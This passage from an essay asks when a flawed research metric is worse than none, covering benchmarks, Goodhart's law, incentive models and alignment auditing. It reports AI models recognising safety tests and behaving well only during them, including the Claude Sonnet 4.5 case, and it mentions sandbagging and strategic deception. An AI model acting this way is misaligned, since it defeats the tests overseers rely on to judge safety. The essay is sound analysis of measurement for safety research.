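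It is harder to say whether the later narrowing did harm. The simulations by Zollman and by Louis and Dubova suggest how a community can settle on one approach too early, but nobody knows what AI researchers would have found if they had spread their efforts more widely after 2012. Deep learning has gone on to produce far more capable systems than its critics expected, so neglecting other approaches to capability may have done little harm. There is a stronger case that the narrowing held back progress on qualities the benchmarks didn't measure, such as how little data or electricity a system needs and whether anyone can explain its decisions.

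### What a high score justifies

Freiesleben and Zezulka argue that several steps separate a better ImageNet score from the conclusion that computers have become better at recognising images, and that each step needs its own evidence. The score has to hold for new images of the same kind, then for other collections of images, and finally for image recognition in general, which requires that the categories and scoring rule match what people mean by the task.

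ImageNet results were in doubt because researchers had reused the same test images for years and borrowed from designs that did well on them, so the test was no longer independent of the systems. Statisticians recommend keeping test data locked away, but machine learning researchers published theirs online. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* describes benchmarks as "the mistake that made machine learning", because they shouldn't have worked but did.

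In 2019 Benjamin Recht and colleagues tested how much damage this had done. They built a new set of test images, following the original procedure as closely as they could, and ran existing systems on it. The systems did about 11 to 14 per cent worse, but their ranking stayed the same. Other researchers adapted 16 networks trained on ImageNet to different image collections, and the ranking again stayed nearly the same. In a third study, researchers trained six well-known learning algorithms on a different data set, ImageNot, and found gains similar to those the algorithms had brought on ImageNet. Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that ImageNet was a reasonable guide to which methods were better, but a poor guide to how often a system would be right on other data.

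Other critics trust rankings less. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing that ideas should be at the centre of machine learning research, cites evidence that the winner often depends on which test set researchers choose, and that random variation between training runs can be larger than the reported gains. This evidence is largely compatible with the ImageNet results, because large leads are more reliable than small ones. AlexNet led by 11 points and would probably have won on any similar test, but a lead of half a point could easily disappear. Most papers report small improvements, so rankings are least reliable for the comparisons researchers make most often. Kogkalidis and Chatzikyriakidis (2025), in *On Tables with Numbers, with Numbers*, go further and call tables of benchmark results epistemically irrelevant, which is hard to reconcile with how well the ImageNet rankings held up.

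Low scores can mislead too. In 2017 sociologists ran the Fragile Families Challenge, which drew 160 models for predicting how the lives of 15-year-olds had turned out, using survey data collected on more than 4,200 families since the children were born. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average, the best scores were 0.23 for material hardship and 0.19 for school grades. These scores show only that none of the models did well with these data. Freiesleben and Zezulka explain that to conclude that people's lives are unpredictable, we would also need evidence that the models were varied enough, that there were enough families, and that the survey covered the things that matter.

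### Performance and understanding

In 2017 Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht accepted a prize at a leading machine learning conference with a speech that compared deep learning to alchemy, because people could make it work without knowing why. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, replied angrily that keeping to methods with a good theory, and ignoring others that work better, is like looking for lost keys under a street light when you know you dropped them somewhere else. François Chollet, a prominent AI engineer, told Koch and Peterson that people in the field build systems and compare what they can do. "We're doing engineering," he said. Ngo also uses the word "engineering" for work towards a metric chosen in advance.

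LeCun's argument is a good reason to use a method before anyone understands it, but it doesn't show that understanding will follow. Koch and Peterson support their claim that theory has declined mostly with quotations like these, and they don't measure how much researchers understood before and after. The success of deep learning also created the modern field of interpretability. Some of the understanding may come later, as thermodynamics came after the steam engine.

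The failed attempt at machine translation shows that performance and understanding are only loosely connected. ALPAC thought the most important result of this work, by far, was its effect on linguistics. Linguists had believed that most ordinary sentences have only one possible grammatical structure. When researchers used computers to apply reasonable grammars to such sentences, they found many ambiguities that people don't notice. The project missed its target almost completely, and a score for translation quality would not have reflected this discovery. Conversely, the speech researchers of the late 1980s made rapid progress on their target with a method that used very little of what linguists knew.

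We can't tell from the history of AI how much of its progress came from benchmarks, because no comparable field had the same computers and data but no benchmarks. Liberman and Wayne themselves credit steady funding, growing collections of data and faster computers as well as the common task method, according to a summary of their account published by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). Benchmarks that led to progress are also easier to remember than the many that didn't.

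DARPA also benefited from choosing tasks whose answers were easy to check. Speech researchers could agree on what a correct transcript was without a theory of language, because anyone could listen to the recording and check. The people who met at Dartmouth in 1956 wanted to know what intelligence is, and nobody could have written a set of correct answers to test their work against.

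## Is a bad metric worse than no metric?

DARPA chose tasks with answers that anyone could check. A field without such tasks may have to choose between a doubtful metric and none. In the discussion of *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science*, Ngo wrote that bad metrics are worse than no metrics because they actively confuse people. Marks strongly agreed and extended the claim to concrete problems in general. He said he sometimes sends other researchers irritable messages telling them that they are pulling the field in the wrong direction.

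Marks believes his own metric could become a good one, while Ngo expects any proxy that people design for alignment to be bad, because of the nature of the problem. Both say that a bad metric is worse than no metric, but this could be true in one field and false in another, depending on what researchers would rely on if they had no metric.

### What guides research without a metric

Ngo's main answer is researchers' own judgement, which can take account of things no test includes. But people may be worse at judging than they think. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) took pairs of ideas from AI papers and asked 25 human experts to predict which would do better on a set of benchmarks. Guessing would be right half the time. On ideas about language processing, an AI system built for the task was right 64.4 per cent of the time, and the experts did much worse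 than the system.

The experts were predicting outcomes, whereas a researcher who judges a finished project has seen the results, so this doesn't refute what Ngo says about great researchers. It does suggest that judgement is weak when people are deciding what to work on. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026), which studies a similar task, is less pessimistic. It says that outcomes are very hard to predict, but that researchers routinely form useful intuitions from patterns in earlier work.

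A field can also judge work by how peers receive it. In 2014 the organisers of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, had two independent committees review a tenth of the submissions. *Auctions and Peer Prediction for Academic Peer Review* (2021) reports a correlation of 0.546 between the committees' scores for the same paper, where 0 would mean no relation and 1 a perfect one. In *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021), the organisers, Cortes and Lawrence, compared the scores with each paper's citations. They found no correlation for accepted papers and a correlation of 0.22 for rejected papers that they could trace to another outlet.

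The first result is weaker evidence against the review scores than it looks, because nearly all accepted papers had scored well, and a correlation usually shrinks when the scores cover a narrow range. Citations are also a doubtful measure of quality. But the reviewers' scores matched each other much better than they matched what happened later, and people can agree because they share prejudices. Researchers whose work was popular also get more say over what becomes popular next.

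Novel predictions are harder to fake, and Ngo calls them the real objective metric of science. But making them requires a precise enough theory, and the test may come much later. Einstein predicted gravitational waves in 1916, and physicists first detected them directly in 2015. Marks's preferred evidence, solving a problem that nobody else can solve, has a similar drawback. It can confirm an insight someone already has, but it gives little guidance to people still looking for one. In alignment, many researchers care most about controlling systems far more capable than today's, and nobody can yet test a solution on such a system.

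Olah and Jermyn propose another guide for qualitative work, which they call the signal of structure. This is a pattern in what researchers observe that can't come from noise, the instrument or some other source, so it must reflect something in the object of study, even if nobody understands what. When Robert Hooke drew the cells he saw under his microscope in the seventeenth century, he didn't need error bars. A flawed lens can blur an image or add a flare, but it can't produce rows of little compartments. The discovery would have been just as convincing if Hooke had looked at hundreds of dull specimens first and reported only this one. Olah and Jermyn compare the signal to a test of statistical significance for a pattern that nobody predicted.

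Structure in a result can also mislead. The saliency maps that fooled interpretability researchers were full of structure, but much of it came from the photograph rather than the network. Researchers therefore have to rule out every other source of a pattern before they credit it to the thing they are studying. Even then, they know only that they have found something real. They can't tell from the pattern whether the finding matters, or which of two modest results is better.

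Successful predictions, solved problems and striking patterns are strong evidence, but they are rare. Researchers in a field without a metric rely mostly on judgement and on how others receive their work when making everyday decisions about what to try next.

### Choosing one project out of 100

A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose a funder can back one of 100 projects, whose true values follow a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with average 0 and standard deviation 1), so about two thirds lie between −1 and 1. The funder can't see the true values, so it backs the project that ranks highest on some signal, such as a senior researcher's opinion or a benchmark score. The signal's correlation with true value is r.

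On average, the highest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution is 2.51, according to the table in *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*. If the signal is also normal, a project that scores s on it has an average true value of r × s. The project the funder picks therefore has an expected value of

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{value}] = 2.51\,r.$$

Perfect knowledge would give 2.51 and a random choice 0, so r is the share of the possible gain that the funder gets.

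Suppose that judgement has a correlation of 0.3, which means picking the better of two random projects about 60 per cent of the time. This correlation may be too high for most researchers and too low for the great ones Ngo has in mind. Judgement alone then gives an expected value of 0.75. If the funder replaces it with a metric, the expected value rises to 1.25 if the metric's correlation is 0.5, but falls to 0.25 if the correlation is only 0.1.

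The funder could also use both. If the errors in the two signals are independent, the best weighted combination has a correlation R given by

$$\frac{R^2}{1-R^2} = \frac{r_1^2}{1-r_1^2} + \frac{r_2^2}{1-r_2^2}.$$

If judgement has a correlation of 0.3 and the metric 0.5, R is about 0.55 and the expected value is 1.38. If the metric's correlation is only 0.1, the expected value is 0.79, still slightly better than judgement alone, whereas replacing judgement with that metric loses the funder two thirds of the gain. This is an old result in personnel selection. *Prediction by Combined Scores*, a textbook chapter on choosing employees, gives the rule that the best combination of several tests correlates with the outcome at least as well as any single test does.

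| How the funder chooses | Expected value with a 0.5 metric | Expected value with a 0.1 metric |
|---|---|---|
| Judgement alone | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Metric alone | 1.25 | 0.25 |
| Best combination | 1.38 | 0.79 |
| Equal weight on both | 1.32 | 0.70 |
| Drop the lower half by metric, then use judgement | 0.97 | 0.75 |

In this model, a weak metric does harm only when it displaces better judgement, because a funder who knows that it is weak can give it little weight.

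The best weight for the 0.1 metric is about 0.3 times the weight on judgement, and the metric starts to do harm above about 0.7 times. But nobody in a young field knows the correlations, so a funder can't tell which metric they have. They could reasonably give the metric and their judgement equal weight, which would gain them 0.57 if the metric were the good one and lose them 0.05 if it were the bad one.

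Assuming that the errors are independent is also favourable. If researchers have formed their taste by watching which methods win on the benchmark, their judgement will repeat the benchmark's mistakes. Once the 0.3 and 0.5 signals have a correlation of 0.6 with each other, judgement adds nothing to the metric. A field that wants to use both judgement and the metric has to keep some people whose opinions don't come from the scores.

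Whether a metric is better than none also depends on whose judgement it replaces. A researcher whose opinions had a correlation of 0.6 with true value would do worse by following the 0.5 metric, while one at 0.3 would do better. Ngo thinks mainly about great researchers. Marks, who complains of a field that depends on a few thought leaders, has more reason to think about everyone else. They can therefore accept the same slogan and agree on how accurate a particular metric is, but still disagree about whether it is better than none.

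Almost any useful metric will usually fail to pick the best project. In simulations, *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* found that a metric needs a correlation of about 0.91 with true quality to have an even chance of giving the best of 100 candidates the top score. Critics' occasional complaint that the highest-scoring method wasn't the best therefore carries little weight. A metric should be judged by how good its choices are on average, compared with those people would have made without it.

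### Work that the metric doesn't record

In the model, the 100 projects are the same whatever the funder does, but real researchers change their work when they know how others will judge it. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studied this problem in employment, beginning with a dispute over whether schools should pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Opponents argued that a fixed salary would be better because teachers paid by test scores would neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing, which the tests didn't cover.

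Holmstrom and Milgrom showed when a bad metric is worse than none. In their model, a worker divides time between a task the employer can measure and one the employer can't. The worker cares only about total hours and is content to work up to some number, say 40 a week, without a bonus. Both tasks are useful, but the job is worthless if nobody does the unmeasured one.

With a fixed wage, the worker puts in 40 hours and is willing to divide them as the employer asks. If the employer adds any bonus for the measured task, however small, the worker earns more for each hour moved to that task, with no extra effort. The worker then spends all 40 hours on it, the essential task goes undone, and the job is worth nothing. A penalty is no better, because the worker then abandons the measured task and works fewer hours. The best bonus is therefore zero, even if the employer can measure the rewarded task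 perfectly.

A progress metric could do the same kind of harm in research. An accurate metric can be worse than none if the measured task is raising the score but the essential task is understanding the result. In the selection model, by contrast, a more accurate metric is always better.

The result is so extreme because the worker doesn't mind which task the hours go to. Most researchers do mind, since many chose the job because they wanted to understand something. Holmstrom and Milgrom also give a formula for milder cases. If the worker isn't averse to financial risk, the best bonus for an hour of measured work is

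$$\alpha = B_m - B_u\,\frac{C_{mu}}{C_{uu}},$$

where B_m and B_u are the values of an extra hour of measured and unmeasured work. The fraction comes from the worker's costs, and equals the number of unmeasured hours that one more measured hour displaces. Suppose that a measured hour is worth 10, an unmeasured hour is worth 8, and each measured hour displaces half an unmeasured one. The best bonus is 10 − 4 = 6. If the two tasks help each other, the fraction is negative and the bonus should be more than 10. If a measured hour displaces something worth more than itself, the employer should discourage it.

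Depending on the field, a metric can draw effort towards understanding or away from it. An engineer who wants to make a program run faster usually has to find out what slows it down, but a researcher who can raise a score by trying hundreds of random adjustments may learn very little.

Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest that an employer give the easily measured work to one person, with strong rewards, and the rest to another, with a fixed wage. Similarly, funders in a young field could let some groups compete on a metric and support others without asking for a score. Ngo seems to accept part of this, since he is glad that some people do engineering.

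However, the comparison with a fixed wage makes a field without a metric look better than it is, because universities and funders already reward researchers for publications and citations, which are also measured. People who build data sets and software often get less credit than they deserve because others rarely cite their work. Researchers who try to raise their scores on a new metric might spend less time trying to understand their subject, but they might instead spend less time writing papers that reviewers like.

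### When the correlation breaks down

The selection model also assumes that the link between score and value holds even at the highest scores. Goodhart's law concerns cases where it doesn't. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this can happen.

*Regressional* Goodhart is the ordinary effect of noise. Choosing the highest score selects partly for value and partly for luck. With the 0.5 metric, the winning project scores 2.51 on average but has a true value of only 1.25, though it is still the best bet. This happens with any imperfect measure, and the selection model already allows for it. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of problems in the theory of agents, describes it as the easiest form to deal with, because anyone who knows how noisy a score is can discount it.

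*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when selection pushes the score into a range where its old relationship to the goal fails. Regnault's mercury thermometers similarly disagreed at high temperatures. Manheim and Garrabrant cite an instrument that reads too low when the wind exceeds the speed it was designed for. This form is more dangerous because people have usually checked the metric only on ordinary cases and may get little or no warning before it fails.

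With *causal* Goodhart, people raise the score by a route that bypasses the value, as when a school drills its pupils for an exam.

*Adversarial* Goodhart occurs when someone with different aims exploits the metric. In a story that may not be true, British officials in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it. Holmstrom and Milgrom describe a documented case from 1989, when a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, was caught giving pupils the answers to a state test in order to improve her own performance rating.

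Noise in a metric can also do more harm when the errors don't follow a bell curve. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, treated a score as true value plus an independent error and studied what happens as selection gets stricter. With normally distributed errors, the link between score and value among the top candidates weakens so slowly that strict selection is nearly harmless. The result changes if the errors have a heavy tail, meaning that enormous errors are rare but not negligible. In one such case, where true value had an upper limit, stricter selection first raised the average true value of the chosen candidates and then lowered it, until they were no better than candidates chosen at random.

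El-Mhamdi and Hoang derived a rough limit on how selective people can safely be when errors have a heavy tail. If the correlation between score and value is 0.9, people shouldn't select more narrowly than the top 49 per cent. At 0.99, the limit is the top 14 per cent. Safely picking the top 1 per cent would require a correlation of 0.99995.

To see how this could happen, suppose each of the 100 projects has a 1 per cent chance of an unnoticed mistake, such as test answers leaking into its training data, which adds 10 to its score on the 0.5 metric and nothing to its value. The metric's correlation with true value is then 0.35, still higher than judgement's 0.3. But there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one project has the mistake, and when that happens, a project with the mistake wins. The winner's expected value therefore drops from 1.25 to about 0.55, below the 0.75 expected when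 choosing by judgement.

If the funder backs the top 20 projects instead, the metric is again better than judgement. Projects chosen with the metric have an average value of about 0.67, compared with 0.42 for those chosen by judgement, because the mistake spoils only about one choice in 20. So the same metric can be better than none for a field that funds many projects, and worse than none for a field that funds only the top-ranked one.

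Choosing at random would give an average of 0, so even the spoiled metric is better than no guidance. But El-Mhamdi and Hoang constructed a case in which selection becomes arbitrarily harmful, where the size of the errors depends on true value and the worst candidates have the heaviest tail of large errors. Research could resemble this case if people with the weakest methods had the most reason to look for flaws in the test. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) develops a later version of the theory that doesn't require independent errors.

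### False assurance

A developer who relies on a poor safety test may release a dangerous system, which is worse than a funder wasting money on a poor project. One commenter on Marks's proposal wrote that they would hesitate to conclude from a passed audit that a new model was aligned, even if auditors found the planted flaw every time.

A test can make matters worse even if it carries real information. Suppose that one system in ten is dangerous, and that a developer with no test releases every system with precautions that prevent nine tenths of the disasters. One release in 100 then ends in disaster. Now suppose the developer gets a test passed by 95 per cent of safe systems and 60 per cent of dangerous ones. About 6.6 per cent of the systems that pass are dangerous, compared with 10 per cent of all systems. If the developer drops the precautions for systems that pass, six of every 100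 systems tested cause a disaster, even though the developer holds back every system that fails. The result would be worse still if a system could recognise the test and behave well only while it lasted.

If the developer had kept the precautions, the test could only have helped. As before, the harm comes from the metric replacing something better, in this case caution. Ngo's defence of uncertainty is strongest here, because people who know they can't measure safety have a reason to be careful, and they may lose that reason once they have a number.

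This argument holds only if the developer would have been careful without the test. A company that would have released the system without any precautions would do less harm with the test than without it.

### What a flawed metric can still do

People often need a metric only to reject methods that do nothing, which is easier than ranking good ones. Adebayo and colleagues used a random network to expose saliency maps that hardly depended on what the trained network had learned, though their test could not measure how good a map was. ALPAC's figures on reading speed and comprehension were crude and left out most of what makes a translation good, but they were still a better guide than the 1954 demonstration.

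In the last row of the table, the funder follows a similar policy, using the metric to remove the lower half of the projects and judgement to choose among the rest. With the weak metric, the result is about the same as with judgement alone, but with the good one, the expected value rises from 0.75 to about 0.97. This is less than the best combination would give, but the funder doesn't need to know which metric they have. Leaked answers also do less damage, because a project that gets through by mistake still has to impress someone who looks at it closely.

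Screening fails when a promising method scores badly for a long time. A funder who dropped the lower-scoring half of speech or vision methods every year might have dropped neural networks before 2012. A screen is safest when any working method should pass the test, and when failing leads to a closer look rather than the end of the project.

A flawed metric can also be a step towards a better one, as the boiling point of water was for thermometer makers. But researchers who have built their reputations on a metric are less likely to look for its faults.

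### When the slogan holds

A bad metric is worse than no metric if people follow it instead of something that would have guided them better, such as their judgement about which project to back, their wish to understand a result, or their caution about releasing a system. The harm grows when a field backs only the top scorers, when a few projects can score very highly by mistake or by cheating, and when someone can raise the score without doing the work that matters. A bad metric is often no worse than having none if people in the field choose badly without a metric, or if they use it only to discard methods that don't work.

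The first condition is hard to avoid in a numbers-go-up field, because people who accept that their job is to improve the number let it replace some of their judgement. A measurement that nobody treats as a goal can do little damage even if it is quite poor. But a progress metric has to be at least as good as the judgement it replaces, and stay that good after people begin working to improve the number.

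## What properties make a metric a good guide?

A metric's design partly determines whether it stays as good as the judgement it replaces. Marks, Hendrycks and Woodside, and several reviewers of AI benchmarks have each recommended properties to look for. Their advice and a few lessons from older contests and measures cover nine properties.

| Property | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Validity | The score reflects what people say it reflects |
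| Distinctness | The score doesn't merely follow something else, such as general capability |
| Fine grading | Small improvements show up in the score |
| Reach | People can make honest progress on the task with methods they have or could soon develop |
| Headroom | Scores can go on improving for years |
| Generality | Many researchers can work on the task, and their gains carry over to other problems |
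| Cheap repetition | One researcher can run the test many times during a project |
| Resistance to gaming | It is hard to improve the score without making real progress |
| Survival of a change of theory | People can still use the score after they revise their basic concepts |

Nobody has measured how much each property adds to a field's progress. The evidence for them comes mostly from metrics that went wrong.

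### Validity

A score is evidence of an ability only if a system needs that ability to get the score, and it may be impossible to prove that it does. *Benchmarks as Microscopes* (Saxon, Holtzman and colleagues, 2024) uses an exam to explain why high scores don't justify many of the claims people make about AI: a student who knows the subject and a sheet of paper with the answers on it would both get 100 per cent.

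Such doubts are common. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) reviewed about 100 critiques of benchmarks from 2014 to 2024, more than half of them published in 2023 or later. Critics repeatedly questioned whether benchmarks test what people say they test. Eriksson and colleagues concluded that benchmarks need as much scrutiny as the AI models people judge with them.

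Freiesleben and Zezulka take from educational testing the idea that validity belongs to the conclusion someone draws from a score, rather than to the test. Two people who disagree about whether ImageNet is valid may therefore both be right, if one is considering how it ranks methods and the other is considering how often those methods would classify new photographs correctly.

Before starting work on a proxy task, Nanda and colleagues check its validity by asking whether success would change their minds about progress towards the target. A lie-detection benchmark fails this test if a detector can do well by catching only explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now". A high score wouldn't be good evidence that the detector would catch a model that deceives people strategically.

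How well a metric guides research depends heavily on how easily a useless method could score well on it. Suppose a researcher thinks a new lie detector has a 20 per cent chance of working on strategic deception, and that a working detector would pass the benchmark 90 per cent of the time. A pass should raise the researcher's estimate to only 27 per cent if a useless detector would pass 60 per cent of the time, but to 69 per cent if a useless detector would pass 10 per cent of the time.

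Researchers who haven't thought of the shortcut will give the wrong answer to Nanda's question, so he and his colleagues recommend regularly looking for ways a proxy could diverge from the target. Their approach also partly answers Ngo's complaint that metrics distract people from understanding, because a proxy task can test a prediction. For example, someone who claims to know why a model acted deceptively can name a small change to the prompt that should stop the deception, and then try it.

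### Distinctness from general capability

A useless safety method can appear to work because the model it was tried on has become more capable. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Richard Ren and colleagues studied this problem by measuring how closely dozens of language models' results on safety benchmarks followed their general capability. They scored each model's capability by combining its results on ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning into their first principal component, the weighted sum that captures as much as possible of the variation between models.

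Scores on several safety benchmarks correlated strongly with model capability. The correlation was about 0.8 for both TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, and ETHICS, which tests moral judgement. Ren and colleagues called presenting capability gains as safety gains "safetywashing". Scores on other benchmarks were less closely tied to capability, and more capable models did worse on a test of dangerous knowledge, which a safe model should lack.

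The choice of formula can decide whether a metric measures something distinct from capability. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that answers given with 70 per cent confidence are right about 70 per cent of the time. Suppose one model always gives 60 per cent confidence and is right 60 per cent of the time, while another always gives 90 per cent and is right 90 per cent of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, so each has a calibration error of 0. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the answer was right, 0 if wrong), and lower is better. It gives 0.24 to the first model and 0.09 to the second, which scores better because it is right more often. Ren and colleagues found that the correlation with capability was about 0.2 for calibration error and above 0.9 for the Brier score.

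A benchmark can be valid even if its scores correlate strongly with capability. A model that knows more facts probably does repeat fewer misconceptions. But safety researchers can learn little about their own contribution from a score that rises whenever a company trains a better model. Comparing safety methods on the same model can reduce this problem. The correlations also depend on which models are in the sample, because scores on almost any written test will rise with capability if the models range from very weak to very strong.

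Greater capability can also improve a safety score without making a model safer. When Anthropic ran its usual alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly dropped to 0 per cent. Nanda and colleagues recount that the model had become much better at recognising tests and behaved well in them. Researchers then altered its internal activity to suppress some of this recognition, and the rate rose to about 8 per cent.

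### All-or-nothing and graded scores

Suppose a system must get all ten steps of a task right to pass, and it succeeds at each step independently with probability p. Its chance of passing is p¹⁰. Raising p from 0.5 to 0.8 makes the system much better at every step, but its pass rate only rises from 0.001 to 0.107. Raising p from 0.8 to 0.95, half as large an improvement, lifts the pass rate to 0.599.

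A researcher who relied on the pass rate could easily miss early progress. Suppose a test has 100 tasks of ten steps each, and a system gets each step right with probability p but passes a task only if every step is right. The system has a 91 per cent chance of passing no tasks if p is 0.5, and still a 55 per cent chance if the researcher raises p to 0.6. Marking each of the 1,000 steps separately would show a rise from about 500 correct steps to about 600, which is far too large to be luck.

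A metric that gives no partial credit can make gradual improvement look sudden. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) described abilities, such as multi-step arithmetic, that small models lacked and larger ones had. Scores stayed near zero as models grew, then rose sharply, and some people concluded that AI systems could acquire abilities without warning. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer et al., 2023) argued that the scoring rule might have created the jump. In one large collection of tests, more than 92 per cent of the apparent cases came from two scoring rules, both of which gave no partial credit. GPT-3 models improved smoothly with size when their arithmetic was scored by how many digits were wrong instead of whether the whole answer was right.

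Scoring rules explain many of the jumps but probably not all. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues (2024) trained models of several sizes and found that on some tasks, even with graded scores, the models did no better than guessing until their pretraining loss (the logarithm of perplexity) fell below a certain level. A sudden rise in an all-or-nothing score can also matter to users, whatever its cause. A program with one wrong line may not run, so someone who needs working programs cares about when models start getting every line right.

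A graded score is usually the better guide for researchers who want to know if they are making progress, while a pass rate is often better for deciding whether a system is ready to use. Alignment researchers disagree about which matters more when they score audits.

Detecting small improvements also requires a big enough test. In their advice for the Center for AI Safety, Hendrycks and Woodside recommend enough examples to detect an improvement of 1 per cent reliably, which usually means at least a few thousand. If the true accuracy is 80 per cent, chance alone typically moves the score by about four percentage points on a test of 100 questions and about 0.6 points on a test of 5,000.

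### Goals within reach

In 1991 Hugh Loebner sponsored a contest based on Alan Turing's test of machine intelligence, in which judges exchange typed messages with people and programs and try to tell which are which. No program could then hold an unrestricted conversation, so the organisers limited each one to a single topic and discouraged judges from asking trick questions. The winner, PC Therapist, had "whimsical conversation" as its topic, so a judge could take an irrelevant reply for whimsy. Five of the ten judges thought it was human. Three judges mistook a woman who answered questions about Shakespeare for a program because she knew so much.

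In *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* (1994), Stuart Shieber argued that the Loebner Prize, a restricted Turing test contest, rewarded tricks because its goal was much too far off. He imagined a yearly prize for the best attempt at human flight in Leonardo da Vinci's time. People would have won it by putting springs on their shoes, and later winners would have used better springs, but this wouldn't have led to an aeroplane. Shieber contrasted this with the prize for human-powered flight that Henry Kremer established in 1959. Engineers already understood wings and had light materials, so they could make real progress, and Paul MacCready's team won the prize in 1977.

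Some programs can now pass the full test. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported in 2025 that in five-minute conversations, judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73 per cent of the time when researchers told it to adopt a persona. The techniques behind GPT-4.5 came from research on predicting text and training models with feedback and owed little to the Loebner contest. Shieber's argument supports working on a nearer task first without giving up on the distant goal.

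It is hard for a young field to know how far away its goal is. Low scores don't settle this, because speech recognition systems also scored badly at first. The winning methods are a better guide. If a method wins by exploiting the judges or the rules, as PC Therapist did, and nobody can use it for anything else, the goal may be out of reach.

### Room to improve

A metric can also become useless when scores get close to the highest achievable. MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on dozens of academic subjects, was for years a standard test of language models. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, GPT-3 scored 43.9 per cent in 2020, when guessing would give 25. GPT-4 scored 86.4 per cent in 2023, and GPT-4.1 90.2 in 2025. About 6.5 per cent of the questions contain errors, so a system can't legitimately score much above 93 per cent. Companies have largely stopped reporting MMLU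 scores.

Test makers now struggle to keep up with AI systems. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues wrote for METR in November 2026 that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. Hendrycks and Woodside had earlier advised designers to remove the parts of a problem that systems can already solve and to choose tasks on which machines might one day beat experts, such as spotting unfamiliar species among many thousands.

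They also wanted every benchmark to have a clear floor and ceiling, so that people could tell how much was left to do. They therefore preferred accuracy to measures like pretraining loss, asking what a loss of 1.8 would mean. A loss of 1.8 corresponds to a perplexity of about 6, but no one knows how low perplexity can go. It can't fall to 1 on ordinary text, because nobody can predict every word another person will write. Researchers have used perplexity for decades without knowing its limit, so having a clear ceiling seems less important than having one far from current performance.

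### Generality and cheap repetition

Hendrycks and Woodside think a benchmark should contain many kinds of variation, and they warn that it is easy to overestimate how many a benchmark has. A program can generate endless arithmetic problems that differ only in their numbers. Word problems written by different people vary in many more ways, even if there are only a few thousand of them, so a method that does well on them is more likely to be useful elsewhere.

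Saxon and colleagues doubt that a general test can be a good guide to a particular use. Air Canada had to pay a customer a discount that its chatbot had wrongly promised, and they think general benchmarks probably wouldn't have predicted this. They would rather have experts in each area write rules a system must follow, such as never promising a discount the airline doesn't offer, and test it by having another AI system play difficult customers. The airline would learn more from such a test than from a general benchmark, but the people who design language models would learn less.

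Researchers also need to be able to run the test themselves. Hendrycks and Woodside advise against using human judges because they are expensive and slow, and using them may require approval from an ethics board. They add that needing human judges suggests the designers don't yet have a clear idea of good performance. This is too strong, since many good things are easier to recognise than to define, but researchers can't hire judges every time they change their program.

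### Resistance to gaming and changes of theory

Designers can make a metric harder to game without knowing it. Hendrycks and Woodside report that ImageNet's large number of categories helped prevent gaming, though this didn't become obvious until about a decade after the organisers drew up their original list. They conclude that people should copy features of successful benchmarks even if they can't see what the features are for. They also think a benchmark needs upkeep, because researchers will look for its peculiarities and peer reviewers won't always notice.

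How hard a metric is to game depends on whether people want to raise or lower the score. An exam that is very hard to pass by cheating can still be trivially easy to fail on purpose. Most benchmarks are designed on the assumption that everyone wants a high score, but Eriksson and colleagues include among the newer concerns evidence that developers can make AI systems deliberately do badly on tests, a practice called sandbagging.

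A metric should stay useful when theories change, especially in a pre-paradigmatic field, where researchers expect their concepts to change. Engineers at IBM introduced perplexity in the 1970s for speech recognition systems that estimated the next word by counting short sequences of words. Researchers later applied the same formula to several generations of neural networks, because it requires only that a system assign probabilities to words. Parsing scores have been less durable. For many years, researchers ranked programs by how closely their diagrams of a sentence's grammatical structure matched those drawn by linguists. Then neural networks learned to translate and answer questions without drawing any diagrams. Researchers can still calculate parsing scores, but the scores are no longer a good guide to progress in handling language.

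People can protect a metric by defining it in terms of results that rival theorists would all recognise, such as a correct transcript. In alignment, researchers disagree about what such results would be.

### The shape of a metric

In *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science*, Marks proposed measuring how often AI agents find hidden flaws in AI models. He accepted that the scores weren't reliable yet, because he had only one good test model for open-ended audits. He claimed only that the metric had "the right shape". By this he seems to have meant that it was general, finely graded and easy to repeat, properties that don't depend on which models are in the test.

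It helps to know a metric's shape early because better test material can't fix the wrong shape. Marks said he couldn't reasonably have called success at auditing games a progress metric if nobody could replay them, and more realistic games wouldn't have helped. If the shape is right, researchers can improve a poor metric gradually, as instrument makers could improve a thermometer by finding better fixed points. Marks thought that knowing even the rough shape could help people decide what to work on. Another commenter pointed out that research on measurement methods is also valuable, since people will need good measures once they have systems that pose a real danger.

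A metric's validity and distinctness depend on what is in the test, not on the metric's shape. A metric with the right shape but the wrong content may do more harm than a clumsy one, because people can quickly raise their scores and see steady gains. Marks expected to have to replace the test models as AI systems changed. His argument is a good reason to build the metric, but people shouldn't use it to rank research until they have checked its content.

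### Perplexity as a guide and as a limit

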